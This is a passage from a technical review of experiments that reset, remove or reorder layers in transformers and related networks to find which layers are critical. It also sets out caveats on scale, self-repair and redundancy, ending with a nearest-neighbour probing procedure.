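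Removing three or four unimportant sub-layers together didn't lower BLEU, but removing more lowered it considerably. Wang and Tu then trained new models from scratch without the seven least important sub-layers, all of which were in the decoder. The English-German model scored 27.60, against 27.56 for the full model, and the English-French model scored 40.40, against 40.75. Models of the same reduced size with a plain four-layer decoder did slightly worse, at 27.31 and 40.12.

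Wang and Tu also returned the unimportant sub-layers of a trained model to their starting weights and trained the whole model for another 20,000 steps. This gave 27.70 BLEU for German and 41.03 for French, compared with 27.53 and 40.63 when they continued training without a reset. The differences between these two ways of continuing, and those between the smaller models, are all below the 0.5 BLEU that Wang and Tu treat as a significant drop. They are weak evidence that the scores can improve a model, but they suggest that a model trained without these sub-layers from the start doesn't need them.

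### In speech recognition, the upper layers are more often critical

In *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training*, Zhou, Guliani and colleagues (2021) reset layers in Conformers, speech-recognition networks that add convolutions to the transformer. They trained three models on about 960 hours of recorded audiobooks: a small one with 16 Conformer layers and 10.3 million weights, a medium one with 16 layers and 30.7 million weights, and a large one with 17 layers and 118.6 million weights. They reset one whole layer at a time, including its attention, convolution and feed-forward parts, and measured the word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the system gets wrong.

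Re-initialisation usually did slightly less damage than re-randomisation, but the pattern across layers was much the same. The researchers therefore concentrated on re-randomisation and trained each model five times. Larger models had more robust layers, and the results for their layers were more consistent between runs. In the largest model, several layers could be re-randomised in every run with almost no increase in errors. Higher layers were more likely to be critical. The robust layers were more scattered early in training and separated clearly from the critical ones only later.

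The results also depended on normalisation. When Zhou and colleagues re-randomised the layers of the large Conformer one at a time, the version with group normalisation withstood the resets better than the version with batch normalisation. At test time, batch normalisation normally rescales signals using averages stored from batches of training examples, whereas group normalisation calculates averages afresh from each example. A likely reason for the difference is that the stored averages no longer match the layer's signals after its weights are reset. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

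Batch normalisation can make resets more destructive because its stored averages go out of date. Zhang and colleagues left it out of most of their 2019 experiments, and group normalisation can keep some of its benefits while making resets less destructive. Standard transformers normalise each token's vector separately, so they have no stored averages. If a Vision Transformer seems more robust than a convolutional network with batch normalisation, the difference may therefore come partly from the normalisation.

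Zhou and colleagues also tried to put their results to use in federated learning, in which many users' devices train a shared model on their own data. To save memory, each device can train a reduced copy with some of the weights left out, a technique called Federated Dropout. The researchers first trained a Conformer on 373,000 hours of speech from several sources, then simulated federated training on short recordings that the model had not yet encountered. They compared dropping weights from the most robust layers, from the most critical layers and from the whole encoder:

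| Where weights were dropped | Share of all weights dropped | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 most robust layers, 50% dropout | 9% | 6.3% |
| 3 most robust layers, 50% dropout | 10% | 6.5% |
| 4 most robust layers, 50% dropout | 12% | 6.6% |
| 2 most critical layers, 50% dropout | 8% | 6.9% |
| 3 most critical layers, 50% dropout | 9% | 7.0% |
| 4 most critical layers, 50% dropout | 10% | 7.3% |
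| Whole encoder, 20% dropout | 11% | 6.6% |

Dropping 12% of the weights from robust layers gave fewer errors than dropping 10% from critical ones, so the reset scores predicted which layers could train with fewer weights. The practical gain is smaller than this comparison suggests, because an engineer without reset scores would spread the dropout evenly instead of targeting the critical layers. Even dropout gave the same 6.6% error rate as targeting the robust layers, with 11% of the weights dropped. Knowing which layers were robust therefore meant that about one more percentage point of the weights could be dropped.

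### In image and text models, the first feed-forward sub-layer stands out

Wang and Tu, and Zhou and colleagues, trained their own models. Later researchers have mostly tested models trained by others, often without access to the starting weights. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) describe one such test in an appendix to *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*. In a 12-layer Vision Transformer for ImageNet and a 12-layer GPT-2 language model, they replaced the weights of one feed-forward sub-layer at a time with new random values. They call this reinitialisation, but in this report's terms it is re-randomisation because the weights were freshly drawn. The attention weights and the other feed-forward sub-layers kept their trained values.

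In both models, resetting the first layer did far more harm than resetting any other. Among the remaining layers, resets in the middle tended to do more damage than resets near the end. The two models have different tasks and types of input, which suggests that the pattern is related to their shared architecture.

Tran and colleagues offer two reasons why resetting most layers did little harm. The residual connection carries earlier features past the reset sub-layer, and newly drawn weights are usually small and centred on zero, so the sub-layer adds relatively little to the residual stream. Both reasons apply equally to the first layer, so while they explain the general robustness, they don't explain why resetting the first layer did more harm.

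The same appendix gives results for a reset of one arbitrary feed-forward sub-layer on five text datasets. The first three involve sorting texts into categories, and the last two involve predicting text:

| Dataset | Before reset | After reset | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (accuracy) | 87.50% | 68.75% | 87.50% |
| AG News (accuracy) | 90.50% | 76.64% | 90.73% |
| DBPedia (accuracy) | 93.75% | 87.50% | 94.47% |
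| EnWik8 (loss) | 0.97 | 1.31 | 0.95 |
| Penn Treebank (loss) | 4.52 | 6.97 | 4.46 |

Tran and colleagues call these drops relatively modest and put the rise in loss at about 0.1 to 0.3, but on Penn Treebank the loss rose by 2.45. With that rise, the model gave the correct next word, on a geometric average, less than a tenth of the probability it had given before. The fall on film reviews is large too, since guessing between positive and negative would get 50% right. The researchers don't specify which layer they reset for each dataset, so readers can't tell from the table whether the large drops came from resetting the first layer. Several of the accuracies are exact multiples of one-sixteenth, which may mean that the test samples were small.

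After further training, all the models returned to about their original performance, much as the leaf classifier did when it was fine-tuned with layer 7 starting from random weights.

Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, also found that changes to early layers did more harm than changes to late ones. They tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with six blocks, on finding and classifying names in text. They shuffled or simplified the trained weights of single linear layers, two in the first block and two in the last, as well as the position embeddings and the output layer. Shuffling the later layers barely changed performance when it kept the signs of the weights and the number of positive and negative connections at each unit. They tested nothing between the first and last blocks, so their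 results can't show whether damage declines steadily with depth or only the first block is unusual.

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, 2021) found that Vision Transformers also withstand the complete removal of almost any single layer. The later layers change the vectors of individual patches only a little and mainly gather information into the class token. This may help explain why resetting layers near the end did less damage to the network in Tran and colleagues' experiments.

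### Some weight matrices matter much more than others

Mason-Williams and colleagues reset even smaller units, single weight matrices. An attention sub-layer has an input matrix, which determines which tokens each token attends to and what information it receives from them, and an output matrix, which converts the result into an addition to the residual stream. A feed-forward sub-layer has a first matrix, which computes hidden features, and a second, which converts those features into an addition to the stream.

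The researchers tested a Vision Transformer with 86.6 million weights on ImageNet and three language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For the Vision Transformer, GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large, they drew new random weights ten times for each matrix. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from their results. A language model's accuracy is the percentage of next tokens it predicts correctly.

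| Matrix given new random weights | Vision Transformer (79.1% before reset) | GPT-2 (39.1%) | GPT-2 Large (43.9%) | Pythia-1B (47.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, input | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 6.1 |
| Attention, output | 1.7 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Feed-forward, first | 26.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 15.4 |
| Feed-forward, second | 7.3 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 6.7 |

In every model, resetting the first feed-forward matrix hurt performance the most. Size can't be the reason, because the second feed-forward matrix has the same number of weights. A more likely explanation is that resetting the first matrix scrambles the hidden features while the second keeps its trained weights, so the sub-layer adds strong but misdirected signals to the residual stream. Resetting the second matrix usually gives it small weights, so the sub-layer adds only weak noise. If this is right, resetting the first matrix alone could do more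 damage than resetting the whole feed-forward sub-layer.

Because these averages are taken over all layers, they can be small even when resetting one layer is disastrous. If resetting the second feed-forward matrix reduced accuracy to zero in one of the Vision Transformer's 12 layers and did nothing in the other 11, the average drop would be 79.1 / 12, or 6.6 points, close to the observed 7.3. The same calculation for GPT-2 gives 3.3 points, also close to the observed values. The averages are therefore about what one would expect if a single layer, perhaps the first, caused most of the damage, but they don't prove that it did.

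The 26.3 points for the Vision Transformer's first feed-forward matrix are too large for that, because they would require the equivalent of four layers failing completely. Accuracy after individual resets of this matrix also had a standard deviation of about 30 points, so few layers are close to the average.

Depth also complicates the comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large. The larger model lost less accuracy on average, which fits what Zhou and colleagues found in speech. But it has 36 layers, so one failing layer would lower its average by only 1.2 points. Much of its apparent robustness could come from averaging the same kind of failure over more layers. Pythia-1B has more weights than GPT-2 Large and lost far more accuracy, so size alone doesn't predict robustness across model families.

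Some parts outside the blocks were indispensable, and no residual connection carries the input around them. Putting new random weights in the Vision Transformer's patch embedding or final classifier reduced accuracy to about 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Replacing the table that encodes each token's position in GPT-2 reduced accuracy to 7.3%.

Pythia's developers published its starting weights, so Mason-Williams and colleagues could also re-initialise its matrices by restoring those original random weights. This lowered performance by 5.5, 5.0, 14.4 and 6.6 points, in the order of the table, which is 0.1 to 1.0 points less than re-randomising the matrices with newly drawn weights. In their fully connected networks for handwritten digits, by contrast, re-randomising any layer lowered performance by about 87 points, while re-initialising any layer except the first lowered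 it by 1.4 to 7.0 points.

Zhou and colleagues also found only a slight difference between the two resets in Conformers. In a transformer, the residual stream goes around the reset layer, whereas in a plain stack of layers everything must pass through it. The small difference is encouraging for anyone testing a public model without its checkpoint 0, at least for comparing layers within one transformer.

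### Why the critical layers are in different places

The studies that report results by depth give the following picture:

| Network | Unit changed | Where the damage was greatest |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, encoder | One sub-layer | Lower layers |
| Translation, decoder | One sub-layer | Mostly upper layers, plus the lowest feed-forward sub-layer |
| Speech encoder | Whole layer | More often upper layers |
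| Vision Transformer and GPT-2 | Feed-forward sub-layer | First layer by far, then the middle |
| DistilBERT | One linear layer | First block rather than last |

The most direct conflict is between the two encoders, since the lower layers matter more in translation and the upper layers matter more in speech. This may be partly because the upper encoder layers are further from the output in the translation model, where six decoder layers follow the encoder and generate the sentence. In the large speech model, the Conformer layers hold 107.5 million of the 118.6 million weights, so little of the network comes after the encoder. Its upper layers are close to the final output, like the upper decoder layers that Wang and Tu found important.

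That would explain why the upper speech layers matter, but not why many lower ones are robust. Jankowski and colleagues suggest that early changes do more harm because they propagate through every later layer. If that were the only cause, the lower Conformer layers should also have been the most critical. Later layers must sometimes correct an early disturbance or be unaffected by it, and how well they do this may depend on the task and on what the early layers contribute.

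Which parts of a layer are reset could also matter. Tran and colleagues changed only feed-forward weights, whereas Zhou and colleagues changed everything in a Conformer layer. If the first layer's feed-forward sub-layer is crucial but its attention isn't, and the opposite holds higher up, the two methods could rank the layers of the same network differently. Separating this effect from those of architecture and task requires both kinds of test on the same network. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the parts of each Conformer layer separately, which would help, as would resetting whole blocks in the Vision Transformer and GPT-2.

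The results agree better on which type of sub-layer matters more. Feed-forward weights tend to matter more than attention weights in the translation decoder, the Vision Transformer and the language models, although in GPT-2 the difference is small. Some attention sub-layers are also important. In the dropout and data-size experiments, the lowest self-attention sub-layer in the translation encoder and the highest encoder-attention sub-layer were important in every model.

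### Weights alone do not reveal which layers are critical

A reset requires test data and a separate evaluation for each layer. Finding the critical layers by examining the weights would take less computation, and several statistics might make this possible. Mason-Williams and colleagues focused on one called α, which is unrelated to the α in the criticality score. To calculate it for a weight matrix W, one first finds the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of the amounts by which W stretches vectors in certain directions. One then fits a curve to the distribution of the eigenvalues, assuming that the frequency of eigenvalues of size λ is proportional to λ^−α. Supporters of this approach consider an α between 2 and 6 a sign that a layer is well trained.

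If α measured how well a layer does its job, it should stay roughly the same when the layer's weights are replaced without affecting performance. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this on 100 fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. After training, the average α of every layer was between 3.8 and 4.8, within the supposedly good range. After resets, the values varied widely, whether the network still worked or did no better than guessing. Critical and robust layers had similar ranges of α, and so did re-initialised and re-randomised ones. About 17% of untrained matrices of the same size also had an α in the good range.

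The results were no better in larger models. The correlation between α and accuracy after a reset averaged −0.04 for both the Vision Transformer and GPT-2, and −0.13 for GPT-2 Large. In Pythia-1B, none of the reset matrices had an α in the good range, although many of the resets reduced accuracy only slightly. Some correlations were stronger within a single type of matrix, but they were positive for some types and negative for others.

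The overall size of a layer's weights alone can't measure the layer's quality, because one can make the weights as large or small as one likes without changing what the network does. Suppose a network has two weight matrices and, between them, units that turn negative values into zero and leave positive values alone. Multiplying the first matrix by 10 makes every hidden value ten times larger, and dividing the second by 10 cancels the change, so the network gives exactly the same outputs. This argument doesn't apply to α, which depends on the ratios between eigenvalues, so the reset experiments were necessary.

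These experiments are strong evidence against using α to judge whether a layer's current weights work. They are less direct evidence about whether α can identify critical layers in a trained network, because most of the comparisons use the α of the replacement weights, while someone trying to avoid resets would have to predict the drop from the α of the trained weights. That wouldn't have worked well in the digit networks either. The one layer that was clearly critical to re-initialisation had an average α of 4.8, and the robust layers had only slightly lower values, all of them supposedly good. This is only limited evidence, though, because it comes from six layers of one simple architecture.

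Zhou and colleagues had slightly more success with the distance that weights move during training, which can't be calculated without the starting weights. In the large Conformer, attention weights moved further in the higher layers, which were also more often critical. This pattern was weaker in the medium model and absent in the small one, and convolution weights didn't show it at any size. All three models had robust layers, so the distance would not have helped to find them in the smallest.

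The damage from a reset tracks how much the layer's behaviour on real inputs changes. In the digit networks, Mason-Williams and colleagues measured how often each unit in a reset layer was active when the original was inactive, or the reverse. Accuracy was lower when these mismatches were more frequent, with an average correlation of −0.78. Counting mismatches can't replace a reset, because it requires resetting the layer and running the data, but it helps to explain why re-initialisation does less damage than re-randomisation in these networks. When the researchers gave freshly drawn weights the signs of the layer's own starting weights, the units' activations matched those of the trained layer more often and accuracy improved. Much of the damage from a fresh draw therefore seems to come from losing the pattern of positive and negative weights that existed before training.

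## When the score from a reset misleads, and how to check it

The score after a reset can mislead experimenters, who usually take a small drop to mean that the network doesn't need the layer's training and a large drop to mean that it does. The drop may be small because the layer's output is small relative to the vector it is added to, or because another layer does the same work. A large drop may occur because the random weights disrupt the layers above. Even if resetting a layer barely affects one task, the layer may be essential for another.

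### A short branch beside a long stream

A reset changes only the branch, f(x), in the output x + f(x). Suppose a late block's input x has a length of 100 and its branch has a length of 10, at right angles to x, and that random weights produce a branch of the same length in an unrelated direction. In 768 dimensions, that direction will be almost at right angles to both x and the old branch, so the new output points only about 8 degrees away from the old one. The next sub-layer normalises its input and receives nearly the same vector as before. In an early block where x has a length of only 10, the same change would turn the output by about 60 degrees.

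Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* why this favours late blocks in networks that normalise before each sub-layer. At initialisation, every sub-layer receives an input of the same size, so all branches have the same expected length, while the stream keeps growing as the branches add up. Later layers could learn to produce longer branches, but most models are trained with weight decay, which discourages this.

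*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates how fast the stream grows. If L branches each have a length of 1 and point in independent random directions, the expected squared length of their sum is L, so the stream is about √L long. With branches of length 10, the stream's length reaches 100 after 100 sub-layers, at the end of the fiftieth block. The leaf classifier has only 24 sub-layers, so by this estimate its last branch is still about a fifth as long as the stream it joins. Scale should therefore distort resets much more in a large language model than in a 12-block image classifier.

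Trained models follow the estimate only roughly. Csordás and colleagues measured branches in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer language model, on ten maths problems. The size of the branches relative to the stream stayed fairly constant through the first half of the network, fell sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The weakness of late layers may also depend on how the model is trained. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that later layers add more to the prediction in models that gained layers during training.

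A short branch can still change the answer. Suppose the leaf classifier's head separates oak from beech by the stream's position along one direction, where positive means oak. If the stream is at −4, a branch of length 10 along that direction moves it to 6 and changes the answer from beech to oak. Csordás and colleagues found that late layers can have a similar effect. When they skipped a layer in the second half of the network, the layers above it computed much the same as before, but next-token prediction worsened about as much as when they skipped an earlier layer.

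To check for a scale effect, you can measure ‖f(x)‖ / ‖x‖, the length of the layer's branch output relative to its input, at every layer before and after its reset, and compare the ratios with the drops in performance. If the ratio is low both times and the drop is small, almost any weights would have worked in that layer, so the result isn't evidence that its starting weights are special. If the random branch's output is much shorter than the trained one's, you can multiply it by a constant to match their lengths and run the test again.

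The experimenter also has to decide whether to reset the gains, the learned numbers by which the normalisation step multiplies each coordinate. *LayerRoPE* (2026) finds that gains grow with depth in language models. Resetting a late block's gains along with its other weights can make the random branch's output so small that the reset is almost the same as removing the branch. Keeping the trained gains makes the output larger and more disruptive. The two choices could give very different drops in score for the same layer, so the experimenter should state which one they used.

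### Damage from unfamiliar inputs

A reset layer's output can also hurt the model's performance, because the random weights may produce vectors unlike any that the layers above received in training.

Even trained weights can cause such damage in the wrong place. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025) replaced a run of middle layers in Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer language model, with copies of the centre layer. Performance quickly fell to chance as the run got longer. Skipping the same layers did much less harm.

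The scale of the replacement weights can greatly affect the score. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models compressed so that their weights share a small set of values. The researchers replaced those values with random ones but kept their order from smallest to largest. When they didn't correct the mean and variance, changing just two blocks raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, more than 100,000-fold in all three models. Correcting them prevented this immediate jump.

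A reset may have disrupted the network if the drop varies widely between random draws, or if the network becomes unsure about everything instead of confusing particular species. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, saw the second sign when they removed the first layer of language models or swapped it with the next. The models spread their predictions over many tokens instead of settling on one wrong token. They suggest that removing the first layer hides the immediate context from later layers and gives them inputs outside the usual range.

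A better test is to compare the reset with gentler replacements. Here are invented results for layer 7 of the leaf classifier:

| What takes layer 7's place | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| New random weights | 45% | 46 points |
| Nothing, so x passes through unchanged | 73% | 18 points |
| Layer 7's average output over the training photographs | 80% | 11 points |
| Nothing, followed by one epoch of training for the other layers | 88% | 3 points |

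The random weights cause a drop 28 points larger than removal does, so most of the original drop comes from what the random layer adds. Substituting the average output does less damage than removing the layer because the other layers learned to work with the constant part of layer 7's output. The remaining 11 points are the best estimate of what the network loses without the part that varies between photographs. These figures divide the damage only approximately, because removing a layer also gives the layers above it unfamiliar inputs.

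*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls the average output the conservative choice for this reason, but the average isn't neutral either. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that a fixed replacement removes a different amount of signal from each input. (To ablate part of a network is to remove or overwrite it.) Suppose a unit's value is 8 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. Only the midpoint, 5, favours neither statement. Setting the unit to 0 pushes it past its value for the false statement, and setting it to an overall average of 6 leaves a third of the original signal.

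Brief retraining shows how much of the damage the other layers can repair. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 2 70B, starting just below the last one and working down. Without retraining, accuracy on question-answering tests soon fell close to guessing. After brief training on general web text, the model did nearly as well as one missing a more carefully chosen run of layers. They conclude that the training repairs the mismatch where the network was cut and doesn't teach the model new knowledge.

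That conclusion is plausible for a short period of training on general text, but it may not hold for the leaf classifier, because an epoch on leaf photographs could also train the other layers to compute what layer 7 used to compute. The botanist should keep the training short and train the intact network for the same extra epoch, in case that improves its accuracy too.

### Two layers that do the same job

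Suppose layers A and B of the leaf classifier both detect the shape of the leaf's edge, and the layers above need only one of them. Removing either layer costs nothing, but removing both costs 40 points. In a different network, B works on A's output and neither is any use without the other. The two cases give these accuracies:

| Layers removed | Either layer is enough | Both layers are necessary |
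|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| A | 91% | 51% |
| B | 91% | 51% |
| A and B | 51% | 51% |

The single drops add up to 0 points in the first network and 80 in the second, although the joint drop is 40 in both. Shapley values solve the problem of adding up. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. A layer's Shapley value is its average cost over all the orders in which one could remove the layers. For n layers it is

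φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of layers that leaves out layer i, and v(S) is the accuracy when only the layers in S remain (here, along with the rest of the network).

In the first network, removing A causes no drop, and then removing B causes a drop of 40 points. If B is removed first, the 40-point drop comes when A is removed. Each layer's Shapley value is the average of its two drops, (0 + 40) / 2 = 20 points, and the two values add up to the joint drop of 40.

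But the Shapley values are also 20 points each in the second network, where resetting either layer first causes a 40-point drop and then resetting the other causes no further drop. Shapley values divide the total fairly but can't show whether two layers back each other up or depend on each other. To find out, the botanist needs the drops from resetting each layer alone and both together.

Twelve layers have 2¹², or 4,096, possible combinations. A computer that classifies 1,000 photographs a second could test all the combinations in about 70 minutes, so exact Shapley values are practical for the leaf classifier, at least when the botanist removes layers instead of drawing random weights many times. They are infeasible for large language models. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) treated each attention and feed-forward sub-layer as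 a separate member of the group. Llama 3 8B has 64 of these, which gives more than 10¹⁹ combinations, so the researchers removed at most four sub-layers at once, and only neighbouring ones.

Three sub-layers near the input received 29% of the total Shapley value in Llama 3 8B, and the top three received about 37% in two larger models. Removing one of these sub-layers could reduce a model to guessing, while removing one of the others usually did little. The shortcut can't detect when two distant layers do the same job, and the researchers acknowledge that leaving out heavily damaged networks makes the values too high.

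In real networks, overwriting two components together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examines how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about an event that began in one year and ended in a later one. The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred plausible end years, using logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Overwriting one early feed-forward sub-layer with its average output reduced this preference by 0.374, and overwriting another reduced it by 0.517. Overwriting both reduced it by 1.107, which is more than the 0.891 sum of the separate reductions.

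*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a larger gap for attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention sub-layer. GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct name had a lead of 2.57 logits, and removing the three main heads for this task reduced it by only 0.28. Removing them together with their backups, eleven heads in all, reduced it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 predicted by adding the effects of removing each head alone. For random sets of the same size, that sum roughly matched the joint effect, so testing only a few random groups could easily miss the redundant ones.

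The effects of removing parts of a model one at a time can add up to more than the effect of removing them together. *Accordion* (2026) describes a language model that passes its data through some layers twice. The effects of removing each second pass separately add up to an increase in loss of 53.30 thousandths of a nat per token, but removing all the second passes together raised the loss by only 13.38 thousandths.

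The leaf classifier has 66 pairs of layers, few enough to test every pair by resetting both layers together. If this lowers accuracy by more than the sum of the drops from resetting each layer alone, it suggests that the layers are redundant. A smaller joint drop suggests that the layers depend on each other, but it may also occur because accuracy can't fall much further once the network is close to guessing. Test loss helps distinguish these two explanations.

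### When later layers make up for the loss

Later layers can also compensate for damage by changing their output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion weights, replacing the output of one attention sub-layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. On 1,209 factual prompts, a later attention sub-layer sometimes added more to the original answer's score, and later feed-forward sub-layers that normally lowered that score lowered it less. For sub-layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of such self-repair.

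Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, though it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to the final normalisation. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller length and makes what remains larger.

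Ahmad and colleagues suggest that self-repair happens because some later parts of the network always counteract the signal, which is a simpler explanation than the network detecting damage and activating a spare part. Suppose one unit adds 5 to the correct answer's score and a later unit always subtracts 30% of whatever the first one adds. In the intact network, the score rises by 3.5. If an experimenter removes the first unit, the later one has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 3.5 instead of 5.

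To test whether later parts switch on only after serious damage, they gradually weakened and reversed the main signal in four language models that judged whether statements were true. The later parts' response changed in proportion to the signal, rather than starting suddenly as it would if they switched on only after serious damage. Of the 81 later parts examined, 52 reliably opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. These parts were chosen for their link to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for a different task.

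The amount of compensation can depend on a model's size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the task with Mary and John in six models from the Pythia family. They removed heads that together added 0.5 logits directly to the correct name's lead. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, made up for the whole loss, but in the largest, with 12 billion, the lead still fell by 0.38 logits. The smallest model has heads that normally take 1.1 logits off the lead, compared with 0.2 in the largest, so it can recover much more when those heads subtract less.

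These results contrast with the reset experiments in speech recognition, where larger models had more robust layers. They don't directly conflict, because the reset experiments concern whole layers and these results concern a few heads used for one task. Still, if a small model can do without a part, that is weak evidence that a larger model can too.

The botanist can measure compensation by stopping the later layers from responding to the reset. The botanist first records what layers 8 to 12 add for each photograph in the intact classifier, then resets layer 7 and adds these recorded outputs instead of letting the later layers compute new ones. If accuracy falls by 15 points in this test but by only 5 in an ordinary reset, the later layers made up for 10 points in the ordinary reset. The test works best for middle and late layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers affect the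 answer almost entirely through later layers, so reusing those layers' recorded outputs would hide most of an early layer's effect.

Another check is to read a prediction from the stream after each later layer. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) does this for transformers that make predictions from tables of data. In some cases, performance fell sharply just after a skipped layer but recovered by the final layer. In one model, TabPFN(2.5), the damage from skipping an early layer usually lasted.

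### The task and the measure change the answer

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They tested both on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and scored the results in three ways. Two scores used the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, and by these only the first few layers mattered much. The third required the model to write out its answer, and by this score removing middle and deep layers also did substantial damage. The questions were the same, so the choice of score changed which layers looked important.

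The effect of removing a layer also depended on the task. When Llama 3.1 8B had to find the value that belonged to a given key, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing any later layer had almost no effect. Choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage also depended mainly on early layers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, middle and deep layers mattered much more. Removing certain single layers of Qwen3 8B, including 6, 23 and 35, caused large drops, some of more than 50 points.

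Layer 35 is the last of that model's 36 layers, counting from 0. Gromov and colleagues found that the final layer usually changes the stream much more than the layers just before it, and they advise never removing it. The damage from resetting layer 35 may therefore have more to do with preparing the output than with mathematical reasoning.

Gromov and colleagues also found that removing deep layers hurts performance at maths. Llama 2 70B's score on GSM8K began to fall as soon as they removed any layers. But when the model wrote out its reasoning for MMLU, its accuracy held up even after they had removed many layers. This suggests that having to write an answer isn't enough to make deep layers essential. The two studies also disagree about tasks where the model chooses a sensible ending, because Gromov and colleagues found that performance on these fell immediately. Their results don't refute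 those of Song and colleagues, since they removed whole runs of layers from a much larger model, but it remains unsettled how much written answers affect the need for deep layers.

Accuracy can miss gradual damage. In the Llama 2 models, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat until Gromov and colleagues had removed about half the layers, then fell abruptly to the level of random guessing. The loss on ordinary text, measured after brief retraining, rose slowly and steadily over the same range. Someone who looked only at the flat part of the accuracy curve would wrongly conclude that the removed layers did nothing.

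### Skipping and reordering as a comparison

Other experiments keep a network's trained weights but skip layers or change their order. Lad and colleagues removed single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Most changes had little effect, except those to the first layer and, in Pythia, a swap of the last two. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than removing one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) likewise found that the first layer was crucial but that removing any other barely raised perplexity.

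Sun and colleagues changed many middle layers at once. In Llama 2 7B, running them in a random order did less harm than reversing them, which did less harm than giving them all the same input and averaging their outputs. Skipping them did more harm than any of these. The layers could evidently still do useful work when their inputs came from a different layer than usual. Maths and abstract reasoning suffered most from nearly all these changes.

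These studies and the resets of Vision Transformers and GPT-2 both found that the first layer is unusually important and that most middle layers matter little on their own. This agreement makes it less likely that random weights alone produced the pattern. Reordering can also show whether a network depends on a layer's position, which a reset can't. If the network fails when a layer gets random weights but still works when that layer runs one place later, it depends on the layer's training but not its exact position.

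The pattern has exceptions. In the speech models, the upper layers were more often critical. In *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2025) skipped layers in three transformers for tabular data. One of these, TabPFN(v2), needed several of its middle layers. The study tested only one trained copy of each model.

Even two tests that both use trained weights can disagree about which layers to remove. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) chose layers for removal using two tests. One copies one layer's weights over another's, and the other exchanges the two layers' positions. In Qwen3 8B, removing the layers chosen by the exchange test did several times less damage than removing those chosen by the copying test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two tests did about equally well. An engineer who plans to remove layers from a model should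 therefore test removal itself on that model.

### A checklist for resets

Before calling a layer robust or critical, an experimenter should:

1. Repeat every random reset with at least three draws, and publish the spread as well as the average.
2. Test networks trained from several random seeds. If only one trained network is available, the claim should cover only that network.
3. Reset the apparently robust layers in pairs, then all together.
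4. Remove each layer as a comparison, and investigate any layer for which removal and reset give very different drops.
5. Use more than one task, and measure loss as well as accuracy. For a language model, at least one task should require a written answer.

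## How to classify with nearest neighbours at each layer

A k-NN probe doesn't change any trained weights, so it can't disrupt the later layers as a reset can. But its accuracy on the same layer of the same network can vary quite a lot depending on how the experimenter turns the layer's output into one vector per example and how the nearest examples vote.

### The procedure

Suppose the botanist fine-tuned the leaf classifier on 5,000 labelled photographs, 500 of each species. Probing layer 7 takes six steps:

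1. Freeze the network and switch off dropout and any other source of randomness.
2. Pass each training photograph through the network, without random cropping or flipping, and store its vector from layer 7 with the name of its species.
3. Pass a test photograph through the same layers and take its vector from the same place.
4. Compare this vector with all 5,000 stored ones and find the k closest.
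5. Let each of these k neighbours vote for its own species, and predict the species with the most votes.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for all 1,000 test photographs and record the percentage of correct predictions.

The botanist then repeats this for each of the remaining layers. One pass through the network produces the vectors for all 12 layers, so the extra work is mostly storage and searching. At four bytes per number, 5,000 vectors of 768 numbers take up about 15 megabytes per layer. ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures would take up about 4 gigabytes per layer.

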